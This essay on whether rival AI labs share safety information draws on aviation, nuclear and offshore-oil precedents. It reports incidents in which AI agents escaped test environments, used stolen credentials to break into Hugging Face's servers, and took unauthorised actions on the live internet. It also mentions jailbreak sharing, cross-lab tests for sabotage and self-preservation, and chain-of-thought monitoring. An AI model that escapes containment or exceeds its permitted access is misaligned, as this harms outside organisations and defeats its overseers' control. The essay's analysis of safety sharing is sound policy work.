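An AI lab designs a product and races to release it, as Boeing does, and then runs that product for its customers every day, as an airline does. What it would lose by sharing safety information depends on whether the information comes from designing the product or from running it.

AI labs' reports from daily use resemble airlines' safety data. If criminals find a way to make one lab's model write convincing fraudulent emails, they will probably try it on other models too. A lab can warn its rivals without revealing how it trained its own model, and a clearing house could remove the lab's name from the warning, as MITRE does for airlines.

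Findings made before a model's release are more like the result of Boeing's simulator test. A lab that discovers its model sometimes deceives users may have to postpone the launch while a competitor goes ahead. Like Boeing, it faces the reaction of regulators and customers, and it may also have to reveal training methods that rivals could use.

Labs also lack some of the conditions that make sharing easy for airlines. Each builds its own models, so a fault in one may not exist in another, although similar training methods can produce similar faults. A lab can advertise that its model is safer than a rival's, which airlines rarely do.

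Simpson and colleagues therefore have good reason to cite aviation in their case for AI industry bodies, but the airlines' record supports only part of what such a body would need to do. It suggests that AI labs could pool reports from the daily use of their models, even as fierce rivals. The 737 MAX is a closer precedent for sharing tests of unreleased models, and information about that plane came out mainly because investigators with legal powers demanded it after two crashes.

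## What happened when the oil industry was told to copy INPO?

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, a federal commission advised offshore oil companies to create their own version of INPO. They created a weaker body that does no inspections of its own, and many companies never joined it. Fear of lawsuits and the lack of any obligation to take part seem to have mattered more than fear of rivals. But the companies never tried inspecting one another, the part of INPO's work that competition threatens most.

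### The accident

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that was drilling it. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil spilled into the sea. BP was responsible for the well, Transocean operated the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

These companies communicated badly even though they were working on the same job. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, but its managers let the work go ahead. In a survey of Transocean crews a few weeks earlier, 46 percent said some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

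BP had also failed to learn from its own accidents. Its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had three dangerous failures within two weeks in 2000, and BP's chief executive told staff that the company would learn from them. Five years later, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former Secretary of State, found that BP had missed the chance to make company-wide changes after Grangemouth.

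Secrecy between competitors doesn't explain any of this. BP, Transocean and Halliburton did different jobs, so they weren't competing with each other, and BP had no reason to withhold lessons from its own refineries.

### An INPO for oil?

The commission saw several reasons to think that INPO's model could work offshore. One company's accident had hurt the whole industry. The government stopped all deepwater drilling, including on rigs that had nothing to do with BP, and early reports suggested that insurance premiums for deepwater rigs had risen by as much as 50 percent. The industry could also easily afford a safety body. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, far less than BP was spending on the spill.

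The government had even more power over oil companies than over nuclear utilities, because it owns the oil and gas under federal waters and leases out the right to extract them. It could refuse access to any company that didn't join. It also needed the industry's help, since it could not match the salaries oil companies paid their engineers.

But the commission also described differences that would make INPO hard to copy.

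- Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs. Drilling rigs move between sites with different geology, and their technology keeps changing, so a lesson from one well may not apply to the next.
- The offshore industry includes global oil companies, small independent producers and specialist contractors, which have less in common than nuclear utilities do.
- Executives would want assurance that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.
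- Inspections might reveal proprietary information to competitors.

The offshore industry's lack of unity may matter less than it seems, because nuclear utilities were also isolated from one another until INPO helped bring them together.

### "Safety is not proprietary"

Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, told the commission in November 2010 that "safety is not proprietary" and that his company shared its best practices with others. ExxonMobil had built a company-wide safety system after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Tillerson thought oil companies could borrow INPO's principles for sharing good practice and judging competence, but seemed to doubt that they could copy all of INPO.

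Michael Bromwich, who headed the federal offshore regulator, warned that a body like INPO might run into trouble if companies thought its inspections could reveal "technical and proprietary and confidential information" to their competitors.

Tillerson and Bromwich were talking about different things. A company that shares a best practice chooses what to disclose, but it has less control over what a visiting engineer sees. A rival's engineer who sees how much oil a well is likely to produce could help their employer decide what to bid for the lease next door. Learning why a valve leaked would have very little commercial value to the same engineer. Crude oil sells at a price set by world markets, so a company that helps a rival avoid an accident loses few sales. In the earlier inequality, s·v is small for most safety lessons but could be large for what a visiting engineer happens to learn.

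In January 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recommended a private safety institute that would audit companies, share information about accidents and near misses, and compare members' safety records at annual meetings. Some of the auditors would be engineers on loan from other companies. The commission said that audits should protect proprietary information but didn't explain how.

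It also wanted an outside review of the institute after five years. If the institute had improved safety, the regulator might then make membership compulsory for every company that leased or drilled offshore.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

The commission had insisted that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association and lobbyist. API also wrote many of the industry's safety standards. One industry representative told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any company could meet. For years API had resisted a federal rule that would require every offshore operator to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards.

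API nevertheless created the Center for Offshore Safety, the industry's counterpart to INPO. Around the same time, the government made safety management systems compulsory, and the Center accredits the outside firms that audit them. It also publishes guidance, collects its members' accident figures and circulates lessons from serious incidents.

| | INPO | What the commission wanted | Center for Offshore Safety |
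|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Utility chief executives | Oil company chief executives, independent of any trade association | Part of API |
| Membership | Every nuclear utility | Voluntary, perhaps compulsory later | Voluntary |
| Inspectors | INPO staff and other utilities' engineers | The institute's staff and other companies' engineers | Outside audit firms |
| Who learns how a company did | All members' chief executives | Other members, the company's board and its insurers | The company and the regulator |

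The audits are also less thorough than INPO's. The law requires an audit of at least 15 percent of a company's facilities every three years, while INPO visits every nuclear site every two years.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, assessed the Center twice. In 2016 they urged the industry to create the independent body the commission had asked for and suggested in *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* that the Center could become that body if it separated from API. They also wanted membership to be a condition of working in the Gulf.

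Charlie Williams, the Center's director, replied that he would love every company to join but that non-members already benefited, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016). The Center put its audit documents online for free, and essentially every company's audit had used its methods. This was good for safety but gave companies little reason to join. An oil company outside the Center can still use most of what the Center produces, whereas a utility that leaves INPO may have trouble getting insurance.

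Neither change had happened by the time of the second assessment. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) found that the Center belonged to a technical division of API, organised separately from its lobbying. This saved the Center administrative costs. But top executives didn't use the Center to pressure companies with poor records, as nuclear executives do through INPO.

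The Center's members' share of the hours worked offshore grew from about 60 percent in 2019 to more than two-thirds in 2020 and 78 percent in 2024. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy got the 2024 figure from the Center and checked it against the regulator's data. According to the blog, only two drilling contractors were members, and Transocean, which had operated the Deepwater Horizon, was not one of them. None of the contractors that run production platforms were members either.

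These gaps make the Center's figures unreliable. The blog counted 12 deaths from offshore work between 2020 and 2024, but the Center's reports included only three of them. At least six of the missing nine happened at facilities run by non-members, including five in 2022, when four people died in a helicopter crash on a platform. But one happened in 2024 during an operation for a member.

Other assessments are more favourable. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, praised the Center's work in *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 56* (2025). Russell Holmes, who works for the Center, wrote in 2025 that its programme for sharing safety lessons had been running since 2013. Even the blog credits the Center with strengthening companies' safety systems and spreading good practice. The Center has been a useful source of advice, but it can't tell the rest of the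 industry which of its members is dangerous, as INPO does.

### SafeOCS

The government set up its own way for companies to share near misses. In August 2013 the offshore safety regulator arranged for the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) to run a confidential reporting programme called SafeOCS. (OCS stands for the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal waters.) The regulator chose a statistical agency because the law gives such agencies unusually strong powers to keep data secret. Nobody can obtain a company's reports from BTS through a lawsuit or a freedom of information request.

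Few companies took part at first. According to BTS, a pilot used data from 2014 to 2017 from nine companies and protected it with nondisclosure agreements and secure rooms. Scott Angelle, who later headed the regulator, said that SafeOCS participation was 3 percent when he took over and that he had raised it to 59 percent, as reported in Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*.

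By May 2022, 22 companies had agreed to share their complete records of incidents and near misses. The 16 operators among them produced 92 percent of the Gulf's offshore oil and gas in 2020 and 87 percent in 2021, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023). But about 39 companies were producing oil or gas offshore at the end of 2021, so more than half of the producers had not joined. Most of those that had not joined were small. Operators in shallow water, where many small companies work, had on average about twice as many faults in their safety systems as operators in deep water.

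Since 2016 operators have also had to report certain equipment failures. More companies began reporting, but they did not report every failure. BTS compared the reports with other records, such as the regulator's inspections, and estimated that companies had left out almost 35 percent of safety valve failures in 2019 and more than 41 percent in 2020. They reported 101 valve failures for 2020, so the true number was probably at least 170.

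Individual workers rarely report to SafeOCS, although its designers modelled it on NASA's reporting system for aviation. SafeOCS can hide a worker's name but can't offer the protection from punishment that pilots get.

Secrecy also limits what companies can learn from SafeOCS. BTS publishes only general results so that nobody can identify the companies involved, and the regulator can't discuss a near miss with a company it can't identify. Companies can see one another's INPO grades, though the public can't, but SafeOCS keeps companies anonymous even to one another. This protects them from rivals, but it also means they don't face pressure from their peers.

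### Did offshore drilling become safer?

The National Academies judged that the reforms after 2010 had reduced the risk of another disaster, but they couldn't say by how much because such accidents are too rare to produce reliable statistics. Companies lost control of a well nine times in 2013, not once in 2017 and four times in 2021. They were drilling much less by 2021, so the rate that year was almost twice as high as in 2013.

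The Center's own figures are just as erratic. Its members reported 4 of the most serious kind of incident in 2019, 14 in 2020 and 10 in 2021. None of these numbers can show whether sharing helped, because new rules on well design and equipment came into force over the same years. The industry also removed more than 1,800 old platforms from shallow water, which reduced minor accidents regardless of what companies shared.

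### What the chemical industry had tried

Chemical companies, which also compete, already had a voluntary programme called Responsible Care, a set of commitments on health, safety and the environment. The industry launched it in Canada in 1985, a year after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It had spread to 53 countries by the time of the Deepwater Horizon commission.

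The American trade association could expel a company that broke the code. But the commission cited research suggesting that the programme relied more on informal pressure, with executives of leading firms urging others at industry meetings to comply.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared the toxic emissions of American chemical plants inside and outside the Responsible Care programme, allowing for differences in size and type of business. Members improved no faster than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties.

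Their study measured emissions, not accidents or the sharing of lessons. It also can't show whether competition weakened the programme, since members and non-members competed in the same markets. But it shows that an industry can respond to a terrible accident with promises that have no measurable effect, even when its members share a reputation.

### Rivals or weak rules?

Some evidence suggests that competition held the oil industry back, as Bromwich expected. BTS describes SafeOCS as a way to report "sensitive and proprietary safety information", and SafeOCS says on its website that companies don't usually share safety data across the industry. Rivalry between large and small companies also made reform harder. After the spill, Congress considered raising the $75 million limit on the damages a company normally has to pay for a spill, on top of cleanup costs. Small producers objected that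 they couldn't afford the extra insurance, and there was concern that a higher limit would put them at a disadvantage to large companies.

But the National Academies blamed legal risk more than competition. Their *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) reports that most companies seemed reluctant to share information that could make them liable, and worried that regulators might have to release it in court or under open-records laws. Airlines have legal protections against this that oil companies lack. Rivals could also read anything made public, but the Academies' explanation concerns what a court or regulator might do with a report. This risk is e, the exposure cost, in the inequality.

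Fear of rivals also does not explain well which companies joined. Large oil companies probably have the most valuable technology to protect, but they were the first to join both the Center and SafeOCS. Small producers began to join the Center when it cut its membership fee to a nominal amount, and a lower fee is unlikely to have persuaded a company that had stayed out to protect its secrets. However, large companies also have more to lose from damage to the industry's reputation, which may have outweighed their fears about secrets.

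Rival oil companies have also cooperated on expensive projects. In July 2010, while BP was still struggling with the spill, four of the largest companies committed $1 billion to the Marine Well Containment Company, which keeps equipment ready to cap a blown-out well. Other producers can join or pay to use the equipment. A second group offers a similar service. To get a drilling permit, a company must show that it can respond to a blowout, and the regulator accepts either service as proof. Sharing capping equipment reveals nothing about a company's oil fields, so this cooperation was easier than mutual inspection would have been.

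The strongest evidence that regulation mattered comes from a comparison with Europe. Between 2004 and 2009, workers in American waters were more than four times as likely to die, per hour worked, as those in European waters. Many of the same companies operated and competed in both places. Countries around the North Sea required companies to show how they would control the hazards of each facility, and could regulate contractors directly. American regulators still can't require contractors to have a safety management system, although contractors do at least 80 percent of the work.

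Electric utilities have shown that an industry with little competition can also regulate itself badly. They opposed federal rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power plants, and promised to manage it under a voluntary plan. The Environmental Protection Agency held off on the rules. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash collapsed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of ash slurry. Utilities had accepted INPO's inspections of their reactors, but the NRC backed INPO and could shut a nuclear plant down.

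The government never used its power to make offshore companies join a safety body. After the spill, it separated safety regulation from leasing, as the commission had advised, so that an interest in selling leases would not influence safety decisions. By August 2026 it had combined the two functions again in a single agency, according to MMA's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026).

Bromwich's warning remains untested, because American oil companies never sent engineers to inspect one another's rigs. The regulator chose outside auditors instead, probably because the public would trust them more. AI labs could use outside auditors for the same reason, and would avoid showing their training methods to a rival's staff. But they would also lose the chance to learn from one another's solutions, as INPO's members do when their engineers visit other companies' plants.

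## What safety information do rival AI labs share, and what do they keep back?

Rival AI labs warn one another about attacks on their models, have tested one another's released products, and publish accounts of some serious incidents. They rarely explain how they train their models, even when doing so would help a rival avoid a dangerous fault. They also kept their progress on unreleased models secret until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published some of it.

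### What the labs compete on

Labs compete on training methods, computing power, staff and how soon they can release their next model. By late November 2026 the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, were almost level. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, gave their best models the same score and put yearly revenue at about $81 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic had committed to spend $895 billion on computing, and OpenAI $750 billion. When two products are this close, a small improvement can lead many customers to switch, so s in the disclosure inequality is high.

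Investors add to the pressure. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition and the profit motive among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Both companies were heading for very large share offerings, although OpenAI had postponed its own while it worked on safety.

Computing power matters less than outsiders tend to assume. In December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the remark in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If methods account for much of a lab's lead, a rival that learned those methods could catch up without buying more chips.

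Rival labs learn some of each other's secrets anyway, because staff change jobs. Tomek Korbak, for example, worked on aligning language models at Anthropic before moving to OpenAI, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni recount in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. A secret that will leak within a year is less valuable than a permanent one, but it can still matter because the industry changes quickly.

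Some kinds of safety information give away much more of this than others. The last column below is a rough judgement, since nobody seems to have measured it.

| Kind of information | What a rival could do with it | Competitive value |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models and patterns of misuse | Block the same attack | Low |
| Incidents and near misses | Check its own systems for the same fault | Low, unless the cause lies in training |
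| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Improve its own tests, or learn how strong an unreleased model is | Low after release, high before |
| Safeguards and alignment methods | Copy a filter, or train a better product | Medium to high |
| Progress on unreleased models | See how far ahead or behind it is, and which approach is working | High |

### Attacks and misuse

Labs share warnings about attacks most freely, because these warnings reveal little about how the labs train their models. A common attack is the "jailbreak", a request worded to get past a model's safeguards.

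The labs do most of this sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, the association that Trout sees as the beginning of an INPO for AI. It started informally. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies knew. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share such information directly, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

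- flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data
- threats from people trying to break into models or tamper with them
- "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

A company that receives information may use it for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists them, including detecting threats, designing tests and strengthening safeguards. The Forum kept the scope narrow so that reports go to the people working on the problem. It also warns that sharing breaks down quickly if companies fear a competitive disadvantage, a penalty or a lawsuit.

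About a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures. They had also used the information to build sets of questions for testing how models handle requests that could be either innocent or dangerous. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* doesn't give the number of reports members sent or who sent them, so one or two companies could be sending most of the reports while the others only read them. The agreement is not public, as a comment headed *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders can't see how the Forum would enforce it.

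The labs have also used the Forum to protect their business. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing signs that Chinese companies were copying their models through distillation, training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* suggests that a copy might reach 80 to 90 percent of the original's performance with far less computing power. The three companies compete, but they all lose sales to cheap copies. Information that helps them stop the copying takes profit from outsiders, so each company can gain by sharing it even if s among the three is close to 1.

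In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to the one software companies use for security flaws. The rating depends on how much dangerous ability the jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. With a scale like this, a lab can tell a rival that a problem is urgent before deciding how much detail to give.

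The Forum collects what its members choose to send and, unlike INPO, has announced no inspections or grades. Its director told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The members do not include the Chinese labs or SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Forum intends to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

### Incidents and near misses

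In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found three in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, and announced them on 30 July. In each, Claude was playing a game that tests hacking skill by having a model find secret information on another machine. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, which belonged to an outside testing company called Irregular. Such runs were so rare that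 Anthropic could easily have missed them if it hadn't had a reason to look.

OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to carry out its review. McKerchar writes in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the review came after OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that Anthropic learned of the danger when everyone else did. There is no public sign that either company warned its rivals before going public. CNN and The Indian Express later reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models during tests.

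This went better than the response to the NRC's public notice about Davis-Besse. Anthropic recognised that it could have had the same accident as OpenAI, and checked. A private channel might still have been faster, and could have included details that OpenAI did not want hackers to read.

Disclosing the incidents also gave rivals little advantage, because learning that a test environment had a faulty connection doesn't help anyone build a better model. The labs had much more to lose from public exposure, since they had to admit that their models had broken into other people's computers.

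It is harder to tell how freely labs would report an incident with no outside victim. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, and Anthropic could hardly have hidden its discovery from the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. If an agent tries to escape and fails, only the lab knows. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses better than compulsory reporting to a government, but its agreement doesn't list them as a category. A lab could still report a failed escape as a flaw or as a sign of worrying autonomy. It is not publicly known whether any lab has done so. INPO's members have shared reports of near misses with one another for decades.

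Both companies let METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, see more than they showed their rivals. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. Anthropic then signed an eight-week agreement that gives METR Anthropic's transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets the company's employees discuss confidential information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also drew attention to an incident the company had not discovered itself. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

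### Tests of each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and in August they published the results at the same time. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, the labs wanted to learn what kinds of bad behaviour the models were prone to, and did not try to estimate how likely that behaviour was to cause harm in real use.

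Anthropic's simulated scenarios covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. No model seemed seriously misaligned, but Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved best of the OpenAI models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI's tests also covered false answers. TechCrunch reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions when they were unsure, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and were wrong more often.

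A rival makes a good tester because it has the skill to find faults and no reason to overlook them. Each company also had some protection against embarrassment, because it held equally awkward findings about the other. Peer evaluation at nuclear plants is similarly reciprocal, since an engineer who inspects another plant this year may have inspectors from that plant at their own next year.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other less access than nuclear plants give INPO's inspectors, who read a plant's records and watch its staff at work. Each lab sent questions to the other's models, much as a paying customer would, though each had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests. Neither saw how the other had trained its models. The tests also left out GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the testing but before the results were published.

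Around the time of this sharing, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the two matters were unrelated. Still, they illustrate a risk of giving a rival access, since the rival can use it to study a product it wants to beat as well as to look for faults.

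Cooperation may have become more regular since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three labs are also planning a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

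Results from dangerous-capability tests follow the same pattern as the cross-tests. Labs routinely publish them when they release a model, when anyone can try it and judge its strength. If a lab disclosed a month earlier that its model could carry out a difficult cyberattack, rivals would learn how capable the model was and roughly when to expect it. They could also use that month to prepare for similar abilities in their own models, so the results are most useful for safety when sharing them would most help the lab's competitors.

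### Why safety and capability are hard to separate

Fixing a sticking relief valve makes a nuclear reactor safer without changing the electricity it produces. In language model training, however, the same process makes a model both safe and useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in simplified form has three steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people say which of two answers they prefer.
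2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 0, people should prefer A about 88 percent of the time.
3. The lab trains the original model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

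If the third step works perfectly, the new share of each kind of answer is proportional to its old share × e^(score ÷ β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose someone asks how to clear a blocked drain. Before training, 30 percent of the model's answers are useful and safe, 50 percent are vague, and 20 percent recommend a mixture of cleaning products that gives off poisonous gas. With β = 1, training changes the shares as follows.

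| Answer | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and safe | 2 | 30% | 81% |
| Vague | 0 | 50% | 18% |
| Dangerous | −2 | 20% | 1% |

A rival would be eager to know how the lab cut dangerous answers from 20 percent to 1 percent. The explanation would cover how the lab chose its questions, instructed the people who compared answers, checked the reward model and set β. The rival could use the same knowledge to raise its own share of useful answers, which customers pay for, from 30 percent to 81 percent.

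AI labs have published safety research that rivals then used in their own products. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together developed an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback and published it in 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The paper presented the method partly as a way to get AI systems to do what people want, and showed that a simulated robot could learn a backflip after people compared pairs of its attempts about 900 times. Five years later, OpenAI reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size without this training. The trained models were also more truthful and less often offensive. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT, and its rivals used it for their own chatbots.

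Labs still train for both things at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.)

Some safety work can be separated from the work of making models more useful. A rival would learn little about how to train a model from a list of dangerous questions used to test one, or from a filter that checks a model's answers before the user sees them. But the Forum's agreement also lets members use what they learn to create training data that fixes known safety gaps. Engineers who have learned a better way to create training data can't easily forget it when they go back to making the model more useful, so a rule that limits its use to safety would be hard to enforce.

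### Research withheld and promises loosened

Labs have published a lot of alignment research, but they have become more careful about what they release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could hold back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because OpenAI might take it as a hostile act. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers about security flaws. If the researchers were right, rivalry can lead a lab to withhold what it knows about a competitor's flaws as well as its own methods.

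Lawyers and press officers hold back other research. The comment on *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that managers might let staff send work on extreme risks to other labs but not to the public, because bad publicity would be less likely. If so, the obstacle is the risk of bad publicity, and a lab would rather tell its competitors than everyone else, as INPO's members did.

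Two labs have also named competition as a reason to promise less. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and keep its own protection stronger than the rival's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense for one company to keep such a promise while its competitors pressed ahead.

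Both changes are good evidence for the objection's premise that labs weigh safety against their position in the race. They also give rivals a reason to ask what safeguards the others actually use, because under OpenAI's policy one lab's weak safeguards can justify weaker ones elsewhere. But neither change directly concerns sharing, since a company can loosen its safety rules and still tell its rivals about every accident.

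### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond contact with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The company denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns, but it didn't say what information the researchers had mishandled or which policies they had broken.

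The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told Korbak the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied, "talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, that the IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

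Balesni's work is the most relevant to sharing between rivals, because it involved trying to get several companies to agree not to build models they couldn't monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. New designs may remove the reasoning or make it harder to read. Korbak and colleagues wrote that board members and senior executives knew about the effort, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. In September The Information had published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and whether it made the model harder to monitor. The three denied leaking the story and said the article had damaged the negotiations.

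Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. If the researchers broke reasonable rules, the case is weak evidence about competition, and METR is not a competitor anyway. But the three also wrote that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being worked out during the investigation, and OpenAI has not published anything that contradicts this. The steel mill engineers von Hippel studied could decide for themselves when to help someone at another firm. An AI researcher who doesn't know where the limits are, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, will probably say less to all outsiders. Anthropic's written permission for staff to speak to METR removes that risk for one investigation.

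### Progress on unreleased models

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that AI companies normally guard closely. They measure perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between three equally likely options. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of this number and call it the loss:

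perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measured its models on its own private source code. GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). That is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The figures extend to GPT-6.2 Astra and a model OpenAI had not released.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He proposed that labs adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and that each lab promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

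Competitors could learn a good deal from the loss figures OpenAI published. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of its progress in those years must have come from later stages. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss fell sharply. Both facts could help a rival decide where to spend its money, although they don't reveal what OpenAI changed. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing "at a real cost to itself" and called on Anthropic, Google and others to do the same.

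Anthropic did so twelve days later. Kaplan wrote that labs rarely share this kind of data and that he was "responding in kind". The curve begins with the first Claude in 2023 and ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale, on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, according to 机器之心.

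The exchange resembles the steelmakers' trade in know-how, in which one firm helped another and expected a favour back. OpenAI took more of a risk than a steelmaker would, because it published first, before anyone had promised to do the same. The labs also stood to gain from publishing, since a steeply falling curve impresses investors and the engineers a lab hopes to hire. A lab that was falling behind might have been slower to publish its own.

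The figures reveal less than they appear to, because labs split text into pieces in different ways and test on different data, so OpenAI's numbers can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. No competitor can repeat OpenAI's test, because the source code is secret. Kaplan also argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily manipulate it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. According to the models of racing, whether such news slows a race or speeds it up depends on how much the labs trust one another.

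### How well does rivalry predict what labs share?

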